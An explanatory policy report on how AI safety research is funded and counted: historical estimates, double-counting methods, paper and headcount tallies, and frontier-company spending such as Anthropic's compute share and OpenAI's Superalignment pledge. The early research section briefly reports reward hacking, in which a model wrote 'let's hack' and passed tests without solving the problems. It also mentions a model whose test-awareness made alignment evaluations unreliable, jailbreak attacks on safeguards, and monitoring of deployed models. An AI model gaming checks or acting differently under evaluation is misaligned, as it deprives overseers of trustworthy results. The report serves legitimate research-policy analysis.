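# Funding for AI safety research: who pays, where it falls short, and what governments can do

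## What AI safety research is and who has paid for it

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, they fail, or they act against their developers' intentions. In the 2000s, a handful of philosophers and mathematicians worked on it with very small budgets. Companies, philanthropic funders and governments now pay for it, and company laboratories, nonprofits, public institutes and universities do the research. Whether the field is short of money depends on which work counts as safety research and whose spending is included in the total.

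### The research

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities gives a current list of AI safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July, after a May meeting of more than 100 people from companies, governments, universities and civil society in 13 countries. It covers technical research on general-purpose AI but not policy research.

| Area | What researchers try to do | Some of the topics |
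|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Estimate how severe and how likely a harm is | Evaluations of models, field tests of social effects, secure access for outside auditors |
| Development | Build trustworthy systems and check them before release | Specifying behaviour, filtering training data, robustness, interpretability |
| Control | Watch running systems and step in when they misbehave | Monitoring a model's written reasoning, using weaker systems to supervise stronger ones |
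| Societal resilience | Prepare society for failures and misuse | Incident reporting, labelling AI-generated content, identity checks for AI agents |

The 2025 edition had no separate area for societal resilience. Bengio and colleagues added it because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. The change affects how budgets are added up, because screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which a health ministry might fund as biosecurity, is now listed as an AI safety priority.

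Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It can fail when a developer trains a system on a score and the system learns to raise the score without doing the task. In one documented case, a model found weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. Researchers don't know what goals, if any, today's systems have, so most alignment research deals with behaviour.

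Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. When a model gives a false answer, the text alone does not show whether the model lacked the fact or contradicted its own internal assessment. Researchers can sometimes find internal patterns that track whether a model treats a statement as true, which helps them distinguish error from deception. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how often this method does better than simpler tests.

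A robust system behaves as intended even when given unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Current systems often do not. Participants in a large 2025 competition found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

Evaluation means measuring what a system can do and what it tends to do. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for alignment. The model's output referred so often to the possibility of a test that Apollo concluded its results could not give reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned. Designing tests that a model cannot recognise is now a research problem.

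AI assurance, a neighbouring field, consists of measuring, testing and communicating whether an AI system is reliable and safe enough for a given use, together with the research that makes this possible. Evaluation belongs to both fields, since a better test of a model's hacking ability helps safety researchers and auditors alike. But an engineer who filters pathogen protocols out of training data is doing safety research, not assurance, and a firm can sell assurance for products whose failure would cause no serious harm, such as an invoice-reading tool. Much assurance is also routine service work that involves no research. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, which they say requires proper design as well as testing. Two budgets with "assurance" in their titles may therefore pay for different things.

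Safety research is harder to separate from ordinary product development, because methods for supervising very capable systems can also help a company build more capable ones. Bengio and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", which means citing safety as a motive for work that brings no net gain in safety.

### Funders and performers

A funder pays for research and a performer carries it out. Universities mostly perform research with other people's money. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do both. OpenAI, for example, employs its own safety researchers and in December 2023 announced $10 million in grants for outsiders. Roles also change over time. In March 2017, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, renamed itself Coefficient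 Giving in November 2025.

Funding totals can count the same money more than once if they combine what donors give with what recipients spend. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early survey of budgets by AI Impacts, includes an example. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy gave money to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute passed some of it on to a research centre for AI strategy, which the survey treats as a project of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Adding the donors' gifts, the Future of Life Institute's grants and the Oxford budget would count the same dollars three times. AI Impacts counted them once, at Oxford, and acknowledged that it might have missed other cases of re-granting.

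### Funding up to 2023

In 2014, two organisations did almost all the work then called AI safety: the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a mathematical research agenda. Together they spent $1.75 million.

The first large gift came in January 2015, when Musk gave $10 million for a grants programme at the Future of Life Institute. Most of it was intended for technical research, according to an announcement at the time by CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised. By July the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the planned awards at about $7 million over up to three years. Besides work on systems that learn human preferences, the institute chose projects well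 outside computer science, including a study of AI's economic effects and another of human control over weapons.

About $6 million of that $7 million came from Musk's $10 million gift, and some $4 million of the gift stayed in reserve. Open Philanthropy entered the field by adding $1,186,000, an award that Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates to August 2015. Because money takes months to pass through a university, AI Impacts assumed that grantees spent none of their awards in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On those assumptions, grantees spent roughly $2.6 million on research in 2016.

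Daniel Dewey, who helped the institute run the programme's selection process, had become a programme officer at Open Philanthropy by the time it reviewed the grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's own giving soon far exceeded the 2015 programme. In 2019, after the OpenAI grant, it committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A single grant of that size could determine the field's total funding for a year.

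People still cite two estimates of AI safety funding from the end of that decade. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, gave a figure of about $40 million for 2019 in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). The nonprofit is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020 in his book *The Precipice*.

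| Year | Estimate | What it counts | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of groups working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent machines | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same | AI Impacts |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | The same | AI Impacts |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Effective-altruism donations on risks from AI | 80,000 Hours |
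| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending on reducing risk from AI | Toby Ord |

The rows do not form a consistent series. AI Impacts left out computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons, but included strategy and outreach. It based its company figures on conversations with researchers and a rough allowance of $300,000 per person. At the end of 2016, Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. A researcher who left a nonprofit with little funding for OpenAI could raise the recorded spending on their work about tenfold without producing any more research, and several people made such moves. Some of the growth in spending up to 2017 therefore came from higher salaries.

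80,000 Hours reached its $40 million figure by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, making small adjustments and adding a guess for other donors in the effective altruism movement. It called the results "extremely rough". The figure excludes company spending, government grants and gifts from outside the movement, so it is not an estimate of global spending on AI safety. The averaging period also includes the OpenAI grant, which would account for $10 million a year, a quarter of the total, if 80,000 Hours left it in.

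The field's dependence on a few donors became plain in 2022. The FTX Future Fund started that February with money from the fortune behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and shut in November when FTX went bankrupt. Estimates of its grants to AI safety between February and August range from $18.7 million, counting grants listed by name, to about $32 million. The bankruptcy forced some recipients to return money, so these estimates don't measure what they kept. As late as July, the fund had awarded $6.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. Open Philanthropy, which gave about $46 million for AI safety in 2023, remained, as did the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $30 million and is financed mainly by the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn.

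Governments began funding the field in the same year. On 24 April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, which became the UK AI Safety Institute a few months later, and the United States set up its own institute. The British sum exceeded every annual estimate in the table, but it was a programme budget, and the taskforce's remit included international coordination and regulation as well as research. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million of safety grants across 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

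### Whether money leads research

A genealogy of the field's research directions, compiled in 2026, is the most direct attempt to find out whether grants create a line of research or arrive after researchers have already taken it up. It covers 323 events, 129 actors and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, and compares the grants among those events with yearly counts of preprints on each subject. The comparison uses the field's average number of papers per grant dollar to predict each direction's number of papers from its grants.

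Whether funding or research attention came first varied by area. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. Governance grants grew faster than publications, rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Evaluation had no itemised grants before 2024 and then received almost $97 million, most of it within two years and much of it from new government institutes.

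The general finding is more believable than the individual ratios. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, $2.6 million for interpretability research. That grant is more than twice the genealogy's total for the subject, so the author either missed it or put it in another category. Adding it would cut the 37-fold gap to about tenfold. The data include about $177 million of Open Philanthropy's grants, while the funder's annual totals add up to about $305 million. The data also omit what companies spend on their own interpretability teams, which do a good deal of that research.

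Paper counts are also misleading. Preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The method started as safety research and became a standard step in making commercial chatbots, and paper counts can't separate safety work from commercial work. A research direction with many papers and few grants may be underfunded, or companies may already be paying for it.

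### The questions for an official

An official deciding what a government should do first needs to know which money, people and papers to count as part of AI safety research, and how to avoid counting them twice. The official then needs to know how much AI companies, philanthropic funders and governments already spend on it.

If some kinds of research still look short of money, officials need to know why. Universities may lack the means to study frontier models, companies may underinvest where the benefits go to others, and policymakers may be misreading the figures. The reasons determine how much public money is justified. A government then has to decide how to fund the research directly and how to make companies fund or buy safety work.

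## How to count the money, the people and the papers

An official who wants one figure for spending on AI safety research will mostly find announcements, which differ in period, purpose and form. It takes six steps to turn them into a total comparable with others.

1. Define the research. Write down what counts, with a few examples of what doesn't, and apply the same rule to every entry. If a programme mixes safety research with other work, include only the safety part.
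2. Choose funders or performers. A total for funders shows who pays, while a total for performers shows how much money reaches the people doing the research. A company with its own laboratory belongs in both totals, but only once in each.
3. Separate commitments from disbursements. A commitment is money promised, and a disbursement is money paid out. Keep them in different columns.
4. Convert multi-year sums to annual ones. Use what the funder paid in the year, if it publishes that. Otherwise divide the sum by the number of years and mark the result as an estimate.
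5. List in-kind support apart from cash. Computing time and model credits help researchers but can't pay a salary, and their value depends on whether one uses the list price or the supplier's cost.
6. Remove grants that pass through a second funder. In a total for funders, keep the first donor's payment. In a total for performers, keep what the last recipient received.

The ledger below is invented. The official in this example wants to know how much cash funders paid for AI safety research in 2025.

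| Invented entry | Headline sum | Details |
|---|---|---|
| A. A ministry's "trustworthy AI" programme | $60 million | Runs for four years. $20 million will help firms adopt AI. The ministry paid out $6 million for safety research in 2025. |
| B. A foundation's grant to a university centre | $12 million | Runs for three years from January 2025. The foundation does not publish its payments. |
| C. The same foundation's gift to a regranting fund | $6 million | The foundation paid it all in 2025. |
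| D. The regranting fund's grants to nonprofits | $5 million | The fund paid them in 2025, entirely from gift C. |
| E. An AI company's model credits for outside researchers | $10 million | The sum is the list price of credits for 2025. |

The five headline sums add up to $93 million.

| Subtraction | Amount | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Headline total | | $93 million |
| Money in A for helping firms adopt AI (step 1) | $20 million | $73 million |
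| Research money in A that the ministry did not pay out in 2025 (step 3) | $34 million | $39 million |
| The second and third years of B (step 4) | $8 million | $31 million |
| Model credits in E (step 5) | $10 million | $21 million |
| Grants in D, which repeat money from C (step 6) | $5 million | $16 million |

The remaining $16 million consists of $6 million from the ministry and $10 million from the foundation. That is about a sixth of the headline total, although every announcement was accurate. The official would report the $10 million of credits on a separate line.

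If the official counted the money that performers received, the total would be $15 million: $6 million from the ministry, $4 million from the foundation and $5 million from the regranting fund, which had not yet passed on the last $1 million of the gift it received. If the official instead counted funders but spread the ministry's $40 million for research evenly over four years, entry A would be $10 million instead of $6 million and the total would be $20 million. The $4 million difference arises because the ministry's programme started slowly.

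Real records are rarely this complete. Before entering the British government's £100 million from 2023 in such a ledger, an official would have to find out how much of it the taskforce spent on research and in which years.

### Two counts of papers

The choice of definition alone can greatly change a count of AI safety papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a very broad definition. In 2025, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The count includes journal papers, conference papers, preprints and working papers, but only those with English titles and abstracts.

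ETO defines safety research as work on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with minimal harmful side effects in real use. The definition includes explainability, bias, human-computer interaction and the robustness of any AI system to noisy data. It normally excludes research agendas and is less likely to include policy research. A method for removing racial bias from a credit-scoring system would count, but the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda, probably would not.

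Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Other researchers at the centre relabelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. ETO then trained a classifier on the staff's labels. In tests, 73% of the articles the classifier marked as safety research had also been marked by people, and it found 80% of all those that people had marked. Some of the labelled articles came from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety work is probably rarer in AI research at large, so a larger share of the articles the classifier marks there may be false positives.

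ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) reports that ETO has since moved its data forward a year. The new tables list 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with Chinese authors, or 12%. Either pair of numbers implies a total of about 56,000. ETO also says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles in all, so safety would be a little under 3%. The first row of the table below comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024).

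| Period | Safety articles | Share of AI research | Share with American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (calculated) | Just under 3% (calculated) | 21% |

Even these three rows cannot be read as a trend. The first row implies about 12,000 American articles for 2017 to 2022, and the latest data contain slightly fewer for 2019 to 2024, although American output grew by 66% over that later period. ETO improved its data on authors' affiliations between editions, which is a likelier explanation than an American decline. The rise in the safety share from 2% to almost 3% may also come from rounding and revised data.

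A much narrower count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, appeared in 2026. It covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes, one of which was AI safety. Papers on fairness, truthfulness, reliability and explainability were classed separately from AI safety, so this count leaves out much of what ETO counts as safety.

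Safety papers rose from 9 of 2,701 in 2019, or 0.3%, to 999 of 11,979 in 2026, or 8.3%. Most of the increase came after 2023, when the share was 1.5%. It reached 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The three conferences have similar safety shares, so adding it will raise the number of papers but may not change the percentage much.

ETO's 2% and the conferences' 8.3% for 2026 rest on different definitions of safety research and different classifiers. ETO also covers the whole research literature, while the 8.3% covers three selective conferences. The apparent fourfold rise in about three years therefore mixes real growth with differences in method. The sources disagree even for 2019 to 2024, which both cover. The conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566 in those years, or 1.9%, while ETO's data imply about 56,000 safety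 articles and a share of almost 3%. ETO also pools six years, which hides a late rise. Pooling all the years of the conference data gives 4.2%, half the 2026 figure.

Other counts help to show which part of the growth is well supported. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers a wider set of venues, found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The three-conference figures for those years are 0.7% and 6.1%, so the two separate classifications agree closely. *Brainrot* (2026) used a broader definition of safety and covered the same three conferences plus those of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9%, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share grew sixfold on the narrow definition and by a third on the broad one, probably because the broad definition includes subjects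 that were already popular in 2022.

Counts also depend heavily on whether they include AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their keywords and found 2,874 with only safety terms, 2,959 with only ethics terms and 609 with both. The full set is more than twice the size of the safety-only group. A government whose programme covers discrimination by algorithms as well as loss of control over AI systems should compare its budget with totals that include ethics.

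### The organisations behind the papers

Paper counts are more useful for funding questions when they record who supported the work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the full texts of safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and used a language model to check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a backer. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full texts did, or 16%. The number without one rose from 4 to 804, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the specialised safety organisations.

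The 16% is a lower bound. The search covered only the first page of each paper and the start of its acknowledgements, and the researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for those would raise the 150 to about 167, still less than a fifth of the papers. The curated list of names is a more serious limit, since the search could not find a funder that wasn't on it. Somebody also paid for the other 804 papers, whether a university, a science agency or another employer. The 16% therefore doesn't measure philanthropy's share of the cost of safety research.

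The labels are also imperfect, because the language model used only titles and abstracts and the border between safety and neighbouring subjects such as explainability is unclear. The count leaves out much of the field, because researchers publish a lot of safety work as preprints, reports and blog posts rather than at the venues covered. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, only nine were about control and three about biological risk. These figures are a poor measure of how many people work on either subject, and could easily mislead a government that used them to find neglected areas.

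### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the latest headcount of the whole field. It estimates that 604 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety at 67 active organisations, and another 500 on non-technical work at 49 organisations. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one full-time equivalent. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

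McAleese listed the organisations he could find and looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He called his headcount for each "an intuitive guess". Double counting affects people as well as money. An early version of his list included the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese removed the duplicate after a reader noticed it.

Many of the 500 non-technical staff do no research. They include 50 people at the regulator the European AI Office, 20 at the campaign group Pause AI and 15 at Open Philanthropy. An official counting researchers should start from the 604 and add only the policy researchers.

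The estimate of 604 is probably too low. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, because he tried to count only teams that work on safety or interpretability full time. One reader put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the true current figure might be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 people.

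A newspaper estimate for the companies alone also suggests a higher number. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Such a flight can carry a few hundred passengers, several times the 85 people McAleese assigns to the three companies. The difference may be mainly in which jobs are counted as safety work.

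University researchers are the largest omission. McAleese's technical list includes one group of 10 people at a Chinese university, while ETO's broad count includes 6,772 safety articles with Chinese authors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. That number is far too high as a headcount of full-time safety researchers, because it would include someone who has written one paper on biased hiring software. But a list of safety organisations leaves out a professor who spends a third of her time on robustness, along with her students.

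The growth rates are weaker evidence than the totals. McAleese fitted a curve showing the technical field growing by 21% a year, but he assumed that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened. His data therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, whereas AI Impacts put the figure at three or four for the end of 2016. These inflated early numbers make growth look slower than it was. The doubling from 300 to 604 between 2022 and 2025 makes growth look faster than it was, because part of it comes from a longer list of organisations.

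In 2023, the 80,000 Hours estimate *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* put the number at about 400, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 200 and 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. An estimated 800 or so more people worked in complementary roles. McAleese's totals have no such range, but officials should assume one at least as wide.

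### From papers and people to money and quality

Counts of people and papers don't convert reliably into money. A theorist may need little beyond a salary, while a team that tests frontier models also needs engineers, computing time and access to the models. Yet the theorist and the team may each produce one paper a year. Pay varies widely too. AI Impacts allowed $300,000 a year for each member of company staff in 2017. At that rate, 604 researchers would cost about $181 million a year and 1,200 would cost $360 million, before any computing. Papers also appear long after they are funded, so a jump in 2026 may reflect grants from several years earlier.

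Both counts also leave out the work that did not happen. To judge whether a field is short of money, an official needs to know how many good proposals funders rejected and how many researchers left because they couldn't find a post. The number of papers can rise during a severe shortage, or stay flat because funders have already paid for every project worth doing.

There is little evidence on the quality of these papers. By ETO's count, the average safety article has 28 citations, against 16 for AI research as a whole. But citations measure attention, and because ETO defines safety broadly, much of that attention may go to widely used methods for explaining or testing ordinary software. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives a much less favourable view. It started from about 350 papers, followed citations to others, and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to read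 those that looked relevant. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. In its author's opinion, most of them are not substantive, and people write them mainly to advance academic careers. This is one person's impression, not a scored review, but counting papers cannot refute it.

The type of evidence in the papers is easier to check. *Whose Safety?* found that 37.6% of safety papers relied on the internal workings of models, and few drew on audits, deployed systems or studies of people. A regulator who needs to know how often a chatbot harms its users may find little help in the thousand papers published each year.

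## What AI companies spend on safety research

No frontier developer appears to publish how much it spends on safety research. Developers release system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do if a model becomes dangerous, but neither covers budgets.

Anthropic's stock-market filing in autumn 2026 was the best chance of finding a figure for safety research spending, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose a great deal about their finances. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported on a draft that Reuters had reviewed. It gave no figure for safety research. Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive", told investors that the returns were unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing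 power, staff and safety.

The public version followed on 26 October. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a staff of about 5,300 from the same document. No safety budget seems to have been made public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. But companies write prospectuses for investors, and accounting rules require total research and development costs, not a breakdown by subject.

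OpenAI's leaked accounts show that it spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of the 2025 total. The reported figures do not list safety spending separately, and Alphabet does not report it separately for Google DeepMind either.

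### Anthropic's 6%

The closest thing to a spending figure is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly report how they allocate computing, and included a first snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. About 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) explains that the measurement covered one week, 13 to 20 July, and that safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation.

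Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted computing that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. They also understate research that needs people more than chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. But Anthropic classified the computing itself, and a single week may not be typical, since one large training run or batch of safety tests could change the share substantially.

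Converting the 6% into dollars requires knowing how much Anthropic spends on computing for research. The $8.95 billion also covers running Claude for customers, so the table applies the July share to the whole first half of 2026 under three assumptions about how much of the bill went to research.

| Assumed share of the computing bill that goes to research | Research computing, first half of 2026 | 6% of it |
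|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.9 billion | $54 million |
| 50% | $4.5 billion | $269 million |
| 100% | $8.95 billion | $537 million |

The result varies tenfold, and it leaves out salaries. Anyone who quotes a single dollar figure has made an assumption of this kind.

EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* estimates that Anthropic spends $400–700 million a year on safety and alignment, or 5–8% of its costs. That implies total costs of $8–9 billion, but The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* puts Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion. The same percentages of that sum would give about $630 million to $1 billion. Because the percentages are estimates, the dollar range is a guess, and an official who uses it should say so.

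### Publications, staff and ratings

Published research is easier to observe than budgets. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compared three companies, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the subject was safety, capabilities or something else. The paper then counted each item as safety or not, and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

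Anthropic's safety share fell clearly over time, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The author concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally, and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from 2023.

The conclusion is too strong for the data. Suppose 10 of a company's 15 posts are about safety one year, and 10 of 40 a few years later because it now has products to write about. Its safety share falls from 67% to 25%, although it publishes as much safety research as before. The author concedes that something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Comparing levels between companies is even harder because a blog post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to a paper in an index, and the method gives a short note the same weight as a year's work by a large team. The study can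 suggest how a company's public output is changing, but not how much money or computing went into it.

Staff numbers have a similar weakness. Anthropic describes the missions of its Alignment, Interpretability, Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts groups, but outsiders have to estimate how many people work in them. In 2025, McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers. That would be less than 1% of its 5,300 employees in September 2026, but the two figures are about a year apart, McAleese's count was narrow, and the 5,300 include salespeople and lawyers.

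The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their conduct. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The panel considers safety research and support for outside researchers, but also whistleblowing policies and risk assessments, so a company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy without spending more on research. The panel also relies on public documents and on what companies choose to tell it.

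### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. The team had that long to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who already ran its alignment research, led the team. That December, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers as part of the same programme.

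OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the computing it had "secured" by July 2023. Many readers took it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing, which would have grown with the company's capacity. That capacity, measured in data centres, roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the pledge counted only the capacity OpenAI was running in July 2023, a fifth of it would have been about 2% of capacity two years later. The pledge would be larger if "secured" also included computing that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The announcement also didn't specify how much the team would get in each of the four years.

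The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI published no account of what it delivered, so the evidence that it fell short comes from former staff and unnamed sources, whose accounts agree.

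When a company pledges a percentage of its computing power to a safety team, officials should ask what total the percentage applies to, how much will arrive each year, who will publish the amounts delivered, and who can overrule the team when a product group wants the same chips. OpenAI's announcement didn't settle any of these points in a way that outsiders could check, and when the team's leaders left, nobody outside the company had a right to demand the rest of what it had pledged.

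In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is separate from the company's earlier pledge. Detectors that need little computing check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to AI agents for closer examination. The 20% is extra computing relative to the activity being monitored, and it varies with the workload. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that it isn't a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. Most of it is the cost of running a safeguard, so officials should list it separately from research.

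### Safety work that is also product work

Even a company that wanted to publish its safety budget would have trouble deciding what to include. A language model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. To make it useful, developers train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own attempts. This training turns the model into a product by teaching it to do what users ask. It also makes the model safer by teaching it to refuse to help with a biological weapon and to stay within the limits its developer sets, and the same team does both jobs on the same chips.

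AI companies themselves link safety to their commercial and capability work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher, and argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that such a system could also do safety and alignment research. By that reasoning, part of the cost of this capability project could count as safety spending.

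A company's reported safety share can depend more on how it classifies research than on how much it spends. For example, a company might use 6% of its research computing on work that helps only safety, 24% on work that helps both safety and capability, and 70% on work that helps only capability. It could truthfully report a safety share of 6% or 30%, depending on whether it counts the work that helps both. Anthropic's rule favors the lower figure, at least where work helps safety and capability equally.

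Companies may have reason to define safety research more loosely once their reported spending on it has consequences. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition for laws or voluntary agreements that would limit the computing used to make AI more capable. They expect companies to change or relabel their activities to escape such a limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss capabilities work labeled as something else. They accept that no definition will perfectly match what speeds up AI progress. The same difficulty would affect any rule requiring a minimum share for safety research, such as the AI Futures Project proposal that Gan (2026) cites in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

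### The argument over internal research

Companies argue that their own safety research is the largest and most relevant effort. They are probably right about its size. The lowest estimate in the table above, which assumes that only a tenth of Anthropic's computing bill goes to research, is $54 million for half a year, excluding salaries. Open Philanthropy, long the largest philanthropic funder, gave about $46 million for AI safety in all of 2023. Philanthropy has grown since then, but Anthropic is only one of several frontier developers.

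The case for the relevance of company research is that company researchers can study a model months before its release, examine its internal workings, and retrain it to test a proposed fix. Few outsiders can do any of that with the most capable models. Anthropic goes further and maintains that making AI safer requires building more powerful AI. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls this position a paradox because more powerful systems are also more likely to behave in unexpected or dangerous ways.

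Some of what companies give up for safety would not appear in a research budget. When Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed ways Anthropic had failed to live up to its reputation, Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the list included delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological information aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Lost sales are a real cost of caution, but they should be counted separately from safety research spending because they don't fund any research.

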